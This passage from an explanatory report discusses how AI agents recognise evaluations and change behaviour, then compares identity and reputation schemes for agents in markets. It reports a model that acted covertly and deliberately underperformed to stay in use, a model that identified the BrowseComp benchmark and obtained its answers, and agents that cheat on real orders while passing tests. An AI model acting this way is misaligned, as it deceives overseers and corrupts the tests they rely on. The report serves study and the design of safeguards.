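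Calling a situation hypothetical tends to have the opposite effect. It raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, one of the models Nayan and colleagues tested. In a separate experiment on a small DeepSeek model, flat refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 percent when the request was hypothetical, but ambiguous answers replaced most of them and compliance hardly changed. An obviously artificial test could make the conduct of models like these look worse than it would be with real customers.

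Nayan and colleagues also compared measures of recognition, behaviour and control across the models, and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. Knowing that a model recognises tests well is therefore not enough, and a tester still has to measure how the model responds when it recognises one.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give more direct evidence that recognising a test can change its behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found activity associated with awareness of a test and made it stronger or weaker. This significantly changed how several open models handled safety-related tasks, but the effect differed between models. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method requires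 access to the model's internal activity, so a developer could use it to test its own model, but a buyer who reaches the seller's agent only through messages could not.

### Why stated suspicion may predict little

Some researchers have found that recognising a test makes little difference to how models behave. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being in a test. Similarly, the Effective Altruism Forum post *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* reports that, in 32,000 runs with six models, the wording of the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than any test awareness the models expressed in their reasoning, though the study was correlational.

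These results are compatible with a large effect of recognition, because models often recognise tests without saying so. Suppose an agent recognises 80 of 100 tests but says so in only 10. It never cheats when it recognises a test and cheats 30 percent of the time when it doesn't. In the 10 tests where it says so, it never cheats. In the other 90, it cheats in 6 of the 20 tests it didn't recognise, so its overall rate is about 7 percent. Comparing the two groups would therefore show a difference of about 7 percentage points, although the true effect of recognition is 30 points.

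But the results count against treating every remark about a test as evidence of bad faith. Models may sometimes mention a test in passing and then act as they would have anyway. If so, discarding every transcript with such a remark would waste good evidence, and it would still leave in the transcripts where the model recognised the test without saying so.

Kaplan looked for signs of the problem in a study of how further training changes two small open models. The study's questions were plainly test-like, but Kaplan found no less change with the ones that looked most like tests than with the others. Kaplan did find that a test can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise it. After training on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, a Qwen3.5-9B model still behaved as well as one trained only on correct advice, as long as it could reason before answering. With reasoning switched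 off, the model behaved worse as the share of harmful advice in its training increased. An operator that turned off reasoning to save money after passing a safety test would be running an agent that the test had not covered.

### How one test can spoil the next

An agent with no memory of earlier episodes can still recognise a test from its wording, or from clues that earlier tests may have left. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic's Russell Coleman describes how a model working on BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web, identified the benchmark and obtained the answers. Its score on those questions therefore did not measure how well it could search for the information. Searches by earlier agents had also left public traces on the web, which later agents could read without remembering any previous episode.

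A test can become easier to recognise the more it is run. Suppose each run has a 1 percent chance of leaving a public trace that later agents will find and understand. After 100 runs, the chance that at least one such trace exists is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. After 300 runs it is 95 percent. A value of h measured when the test was new could therefore be much too low a year later, even if the model had not changed. A careful tester cannot prevent this alone, because anyone else who runs the test can also leave a trace.

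Published tests create a slower link between episodes, through training. Researchers describe their methods, release transcripts and discuss how particular models behaved. If a developer trains its next model on this material, the model may learn what tests look like and who runs them. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a test in which Meta's Muse Spark named the evaluation organisations Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It presumably knew those names from its training data. It also acted covertly and deliberately underperformed to stay in use, so the consequences of failing a test seem to have encouraged it to hide its conduct and abilities.

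Keeping every test secret would slow this down, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the tests were any good. Li and colleagues released their transcripts and software so that others could measure recognition in new models. Future models may train on those transcripts, including the labels showing which came from tests. The software does let testers replace the transcripts with new ones that no model has seen.

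Memory and shared records give an agent further clues that it is being tested. A selling agent that remembers past orders might notice that certain buyers always ask for precise measurements and never order again. If a regulator uses one account for all its tests, an agent that has learned what the account is for can recognise the situation as a test just by recognising the counterpart.

Using a new account for each test doesn't necessarily solve this, because a new account has no history. Suppose every staged order comes from a new account, and so do 10 percent of real orders. A seller that ships good boxes to new accounts and thin ones to established customers will pass every test while cheating on 90 percent of real orders. To catch it, the regulator would need some accounts with an ordinary customer's purchase history.

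## Ways to carry some history and withhold the rest

A regulator who wants to give a test account an ordinary customer's past has to control what sellers can find out about that account. People who design markets for agents face the same task on a larger scale. They want buyers to learn which sellers ship thin boxes, without sellers learning which rival undercut them or which customer is an auditor, and without everyone learning how many boxes a manufacturer needs.

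Anyone designing a reputation record has to decide who holds it, what it attaches to, who may read it and when it expires. Each decision is independent of the others and of what the agent itself remembers. Others can recognise an agent that remembers nothing, so a designer can clear its memory to disrupt collusion without clearing its reputation.

### How long a bad mark should last

Suppose a cheat cannot change its name and loses 1 a week, as in the box purchase, for as long as others can see the mark against it. If the mark lasts T weeks, the total loss is worth

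δ + δ² + … + δᵀ = δ(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.98, a cheat loses 1.94 from a mark that lasts two weeks, which is enough to deter cheating for a gain of 1. Deterring a gain of 10 takes 12 weeks, and deterring a gain of 25 takes 36. With a permanent mark the cheat loses only 49, so no mark can deter cheating for a larger gain. A registry that deletes all complaints after the same period will therefore keep some for longer than necessary and delete others too early.

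Expiry also affects prediction, since an older mark is less likely to describe the agent's current configuration. After an update, a registry could stop using the mark to predict the agent's behaviour but keep it on the operator's record for as long as it is needed for deterrence. The registry would also have to account for Pei's finding that customers sometimes react less to each offence when they see a longer record.

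### Arguments for identifiers

Besides helping investigators, identifiers could help users check whether a system has a safety certificate and help people find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning one. Chan and colleagues, who describe these uses in *IDs for AI Systems*, think identifiers are most justified where a system can have large effects, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

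Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports a related concern about access from Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer. He explains that the community's security model used to give everyone as little access as possible, but an agent that works independently may need far more. Cossa thinks giving agents this access can succeed only with a common identity system, which US agencies lack. The intelligence community planned to begin piloting tools for one in autumn 2026.

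Agents often act under their user's login, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the user or the agent took an action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that an agent remain distinguishable from its user and prove what that user has authorised it to do.

China has started issuing unique, traceable identity codes to AI agents. Organisers gave out the first 2,000 or so, to agents in key industries, at a ceremony in July, according to 华声在线's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that the new framework aims to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.

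These arguments support identifiers that the right person can look up when necessary, but they do not show that every seller should be able to read a purchasing agent's whole history.

### What an agent's trail gives away

An agent's record is partly a record of its user. A seller who can see every order a manufacturer's purchasing agent has placed can estimate how much the manufacturer produces. The seller may also notice that the manufacturer has just lost its other supplier, and raise the price.

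An agent that uses the same identifier everywhere can reveal which manufacturer it buys for, even if it leaves out the name. Suppose there are 100,000 manufacturers. One seller knows the agent's usual order size, which fits one in 50 of them, or 2,000. Another knows the delivery area, which fits one in 100, or 1,000. A third knows the product, which fits one in 20, or 5,000. If the facts are independent and the shared identifier lets someone combine them, only about one manufacturer fits all three.

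*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) makes this objection to identifiers for people, such as the US Social Security number. Institutions originally assumed that linking records across fields would require consent or a court order. AI tools can now extract identifiers cheaply from scanned forms and leaked documents. A model may also memorise them during training, and nobody can then reliably remove them. An agent's name could be exposed in the same ways if its operator used that name for every service.

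The following case helps show how the designs below differ in handling this problem. In week 1, the manufacturer's purchasing agent invents a complaint and holds back part of its payment to the packaging company. In week 3, the manufacturer replaces the model behind the agent. In week 5, an auditor poses as a new supplier, ships good boxes and checks whether the agent pays in full.

### Public registries

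ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains, where no single company controls the records. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries:

- **Identity:** the owner registers the agent and receives a numbered token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and explains how to reach it. The owner can edit the file or sell the token.
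- **Reputation:** after a job, a client posts a score, optionally with labels and a link to a longer report that may include proof of payment. The client can later withdraw the score, and anyone can post a reply.
- **Validation:** for more valuable work, the agent can ask an outside validator to check the result, for example by repeating the job.

According to Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026), the first two registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026 and now operate on more than 20 networks. The developers withdrew the validation registry to rework it.

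An earlier version of the specification hosted by Ethereum required an agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. This would have prevented strangers from posting false complaints, but an agent that planned to cheat could have refused to sign. The deployed contracts accept a score from anyone except the agent's owner and operators.

This has produced many unreliable ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3 to 15 percent of the agents had a valid file that listed a service. At least 98.7 percent of ratings had no proof of payment or link to a task. The researchers traced where reviewers' accounts had first received money and flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers as probably coordinated. On Base, one of the three blockchains, removing those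 reviewers' ratings left 87 percent of rated agents with none.

The standard's simple average is easy to manipulate. To move an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target of τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Limiting each rating to 100 would slow attacks but not make them expensive. For example, an agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 would need ten perfect ones to reach 90. At the median price on Base, those ten would cost less than three cents.

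The specification does include a warning that users should choose whose ratings they count. The amounts at stake were also small, and the median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it. The study shows that ratings are cheap to fake, but it doesn't show how much damage the fake ratings have done.

In the example, the packaging company gives the purchasing agent a bad rating in week 1. The manufacturer can bury the rating under fake praise or register a new agent. It could also buy an established identity, because the record goes with the token when an owner sells it. If the manufacturer keeps the old identity, the rating still counts against the agent after the week 3 update, although it describes the previous model. In week 5, the purchasing agent can look up the supposed supplier and may become suspicious if it finds no history.

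Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable payment or task. This would make ratings harder to fake, but it would also make more of the manufacturer's purchases public, and under the specification nobody can delete the references stored on the blockchain. An encrypted receipt that only a chosen auditor could open might reduce this conflict between verification and privacy.

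### Names backed by certificates

The Agent Name Service (ANS) works more like the system of website addresses. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) describes one authority that checks an agent's identity and abilities, and another that issues a certificate tying the agent's cryptographic key to its name. The issuer can revoke the certificate if someone steals the key or the operator deregisters the agent, according to *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025). The ANS specifications are still drafts, but developers can already run a reference version, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*.

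An ANS name includes the company's web domain and a version number. When the manufacturer updates its agent in week 3, it can change the version and keep the domain. The packaging company then knows it is dealing with a new version from the same manufacturer. But a certificate proves who holds a key, not which model is running, so a careless or dishonest operator could replace the model and leave the version number unchanged.

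ANS keeps no ratings, so the packaging company has to record the invented complaint itself or report it elsewhere. The auditor also needs a domain that does not reveal its real work, and it cannot safely reuse that domain for every test.

### One identifier for each setting

Friedman and Resnick proposed a stricter arrangement in 2001. Each person could get only one identifier for a particular setting, such as a marketplace, and could never replace it. No one could link the same person's identifiers across different settings.

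An issuer must check who has already received an identifier without learning which one they use. It can do this with a blind signature, which works like signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. The manufacturer proves who it is and names the setting.
2. The issuer checks that it has not already served this manufacturer there.
3. The manufacturer chooses an identifier, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs it.
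4. The manufacturer removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, but the issuer has never seen the identifier.

A toy example shows how this is possible. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power 3. The manufacturer's identifier is 5. To disguise it, the manufacturer multiplies it by 2³ = 8, which gives 40, leaving a remainder of 7. The issuer signs the disguised number and returns 28. The manufacturer divides this by 2 and gets 14. Anyone can confirm that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, but the issuer has seen only 7 and 28. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

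If the issuer gives identifiers to operators instead of agents, copying an agent does not create a new reputation. The complaint from week 1 stays with the manufacturer after the update, even if the manufacturer renames the agent. Honest newcomers also no longer have to accept worse treatment at first because cheats might be hiding among them.

Much depends on how broadly the issuer defines each setting. If cardboard boxes and plastic crates count as separate settings, a manufacturer that cheats its box suppliers can start afresh with its crate suppliers. If all industrial purchases count as one setting, sellers can link far more of the manufacturer's business. The issuer also has to decide whether a person who owns five companies may have five identifiers.

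An auditor with a single identifier will soon be recognized, so the issuer has to make an exception and give it several. Somebody then has to make sure that the issuer does not sell such exceptions.

### Proving a claim without giving a name

For many purchases, a seller only needs to know that the buyer belongs to an approved group, not who the buyer is. Palakodety outlines a way to prove membership. The buyer, here a manufacturer, generates a private list of identifiers and condenses it into a short code, which a coordinator adds to a public list of approved codes. The manufacturer can then use a different identifier from its private list for each purchase. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the identifier belongs to one of the approved codes, without revealing which one.

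The short code is the top of a Merkle tree. The manufacturer combines its identifiers in pairs using a function that is practically impossible to reverse, then combines the results the same way until only one code is left. Showing that one of 1,024 identifiers belongs to the tree takes only ten intermediate codes, which the zero-knowledge proof also conceals.

Messaging apps and government identity systems already use related credentials for people. Palakodety's design is a conceptual proposal and is also meant for people, but an agent could present such proofs on its operator's behalf.

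This design gives the manufacturer the most privacy and the packaging company the least protection when buyers use a new identifier for every order. In week 2, the company cannot tell that an approved buyer is the one that invented a complaint in week 1. The coordinator can block a code, but it never sees the identifiers, so it cannot work out from the complaint alone which code to block. The design also allows the packaging company to require each buyer to keep the same identifier for all dealings with it. The company would then recognise the cheat, while other sellers still could not track the manufacturer's purchases.

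The auditor benefits from the same anonymity. It can present the same kind of proof as any genuine supplier, so the purchasing agent can judge it only by its offer.

### Dividing the link between two agencies

With split-knowledge binding, organisations can trace an agent to its owner only by working together. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in China, which its developers had built and planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026.

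Suppose the purchasing agent belongs to a sole trader. The trader first applies to the State Information Center, which sends them to the Ministry of Public Security for a face scan and other checks. The ministry gives the center a reference number and confirms that the trader is a real person, but withholds their name. The trader then installs connecting software alongside the agent and registers the agent's public key with the center. The agent receives a credential stating that it belongs to a verified owner.

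The ministry can now link the reference number to a name, and the center can link the same number to an agent. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents proof of its credential, and the service keeps a record. To trace the agent, a legal authority must compel the center to hand over the reference number, then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

He et al. argue that a damaged reputation does nothing to compensate a victim, who needs a definite person to hold responsible. This is a good reason to make tracing possible, but tracing is a weak deterrent against small offences. If the purchasing agent held back $200 in week 1, the packaging company would be unlikely to sue, because suing would cost more than that.

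The system also does not stop the trader from starting again with a new agent. It checks the trader's identity only once, and the trader can then link more agents to that identity. The packaging company cannot see that the new agent has the same owner as the old one, but the center can, because both agents share a reference number. The center could in principle use this number to enforce one identifier per person in each market, but that would give it a larger role in commerce.

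The update in week 3 does not affect the credential, which concerns the owner and not the model. An auditor's agent can carry the same kind of credential as other agents, so the credential does not reveal the test in week 5. But if the auditor reuses one agent, a service can still link that agent's visits by its identifier.

He and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The separation depends on law and organisation, not mathematics, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. An owner might persuade somebody else to register for them. Agents that work under another agent can share its key, so nobody can tell which one acted. For companies, a business registry replaces the ministry, and secrecy matters less because company details are largely public.

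According to He and colleagues, such a system suits places where people have more to fear from companies than from the state. If courts cannot restrain the authorities that do the tracing, they say "do not deploy escrow here". They don't judge whether China's courts can restrain those authorities.

Other countries have little reason to trust the arrangement, because a foreign seller cannot easily get a Chinese court to trace an agent. He and colleagues predict that markets for agents will divide along these lines.

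### Resetting the record after a change

The manufacturer's update in week 3 is a problem for every design that attaches the record only to a name or an owner. A registry could instead attach the record to a fingerprint of the configuration, a short code calculated from the model, instructions and tools. Any change to these produces a different code, so the record starts again.

The registry needs a way to verify that the code is genuine. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for relying on an outside issuer to vouch for the model's fingerprint, because an attacker who takes control of that issuer could certify a substitute. Their own proposal checks the model's behaviour, which doesn't require an issuer but can take a while to reveal a swap. A new model that cheats on 10 percent of orders has a 35 percent chance of completing ten orders without cheating.

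Special hardware can prove which code it is running, and ERC-8004's validation registry was meant to accept such proofs. But a manufacturer that rents its model from a cloud provider would need the provider's cooperation.

It is also unclear whether the code should cover an agent's memory. If it does, the code changes after every order, so the agent never builds up a record. If it doesn't, an agent can pick up a bad habit without the code changing. In Cahyono's experiment, the habit of accepting unverified work was in the agents' memory, while their models and instructions stayed the same.

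In the example, the agent has a clean record from week 3. This is fair if the new model is honest, but the manufacturer could also get a clean record by changing one word of the prompt. This is another reason to keep a separate record for the operator. The auditor's result from week 5 belongs in the configuration's record because it describes only the version the auditor tested.

### Whether tests should use the agent's real identity

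In week 5, the auditor approaches the purchasing agent already in use, so the agent acts under its own name. Auditors also run separate copies of an agent in closed environments, where mistakes can do no harm. They then have to decide what name to show each copy.

A name that contains the word "test" would show the agent that it is being tested. In peralice's experiment, a single revealing line sharply reduced cheating. Even an ordinary-looking name could reveal the test if it differed from the one in the agent's notes.

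But giving the copy everything that belongs to the deployed agent would be risky. If it had the real signing key, it could commit the manufacturer to actual contracts. Mixing test results into the public record could also mislead other people. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 100 real orders, but recognises 100 tests as tests and passes them all. Its combined record would be 95 percent honest, although real sellers can expect honesty in only 90 percent of orders. Including tests designed to provoke cheating could likewise make an agent look worse than it is.

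The best way to test a copy of a deployed agent is probably to let it observe what the deployed agent can, while keeping whatever outsiders rely on separate. The copy would see the deployed agent's name, instructions and tools, and a snapshot of its memory. The surrounding software would sign the copy's messages with a key that is useless outside the test. The auditor would record the results separately, under the configuration tested, and delete the copy's memories so that the deployed agent did not learn what the test looked like.

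An agent that can search a public registry might notice that its order is missing, so the auditor would have to simulate the registry too. If the auditor published each result immediately, agents could work out which suppliers had been testing them. The auditor could instead wait and publish only a total for 20 or 30 tests.

An experimenter could measure how much the name matters by giving copies of one agent the same orders, which tempt them to cheat, under its usual name, an unfamiliar name and a name that mentions a test. If the copies cheated equally often under all three, auditors could use whichever was most convenient.

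### Comparing the designs

The table rates each design as if it were used alone. Ratings marked E draw on experiments or field data, and those marked R rest on reasoning.

| Design and status | Deterrence | Resistance to whitewashing | Resistance to collusion | Difficulty of recognising tests | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 (draft standard; two of three registries deployed) | Weak while ratings are cheap to fake (E) | Weak (R) | Weak, since rivals can identify one another (R) | Low, since agents can look up testers (R) | Poor (R) |
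| Agent Name Service (draft) | Moderate if others keep ratings (R) | Moderate, since a new domain lacks history (R) | Weak (R) | Low if testers reuse a domain (R) | Low (R) |
| One identifier per setting (proposed) | Moderate to strong (E) | Strong (R) | Weak (R) | Low unless auditors get extra identifiers (R) | Good between settings, low within one (R) |
| Private credentials, new identifier each time (in use for people, proposed for agents) | Weak (E) | No record to escape (R) | Moderate in large markets (R) | High (R) | Strong (R) |
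| Split-knowledge binding (built, launch planned for 2026) | Strong for serious offences, weak for small ones (R) | Weak in everyday trade (R) | Weak, but helps investigators (R) | Fairly high (R) | Good towards companies, weak towards the state (R) |
| Configuration binding (proposed) | Weak without an operator record (R) | Weak without an operator record (R) | Possibly negative (R) | No direct effect (R) | Moderate (R) |

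Even the ratings marked E draw on indirect evidence. Xiong and colleagues measured how easily people can fake ratings, not whether honest ones deter misconduct. The rating for one identifier per setting relies on experiments in which agents could not change their names, and records raised cooperation a lot in the gossip game and less in CoopEval. The rating for private credentials relies on the same studies, in which most models defected when nobody could learn about their past.

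Configuration binding gets the worst rating for collusion because a public fingerprint would let agents recognize copies of themselves. Long and Teplica found that this information can change how generously models behave, making them more generous in some cases and less in others. A registry could avoid the problem by showing only when the configuration last changed.

Combining designs removes several weaknesses. The manufacturer could have one identifier for the packaging market with two records, one that resets after each update and one that follows the manufacturer itself. Sellers could see a summary of its conduct, but not its individual orders. The issuer could give auditors extra identifiers with realistic histories. But it could also use this power to invent any number of false traders, so someone independent would have to check how many extra identifiers it had created and who was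 using them.
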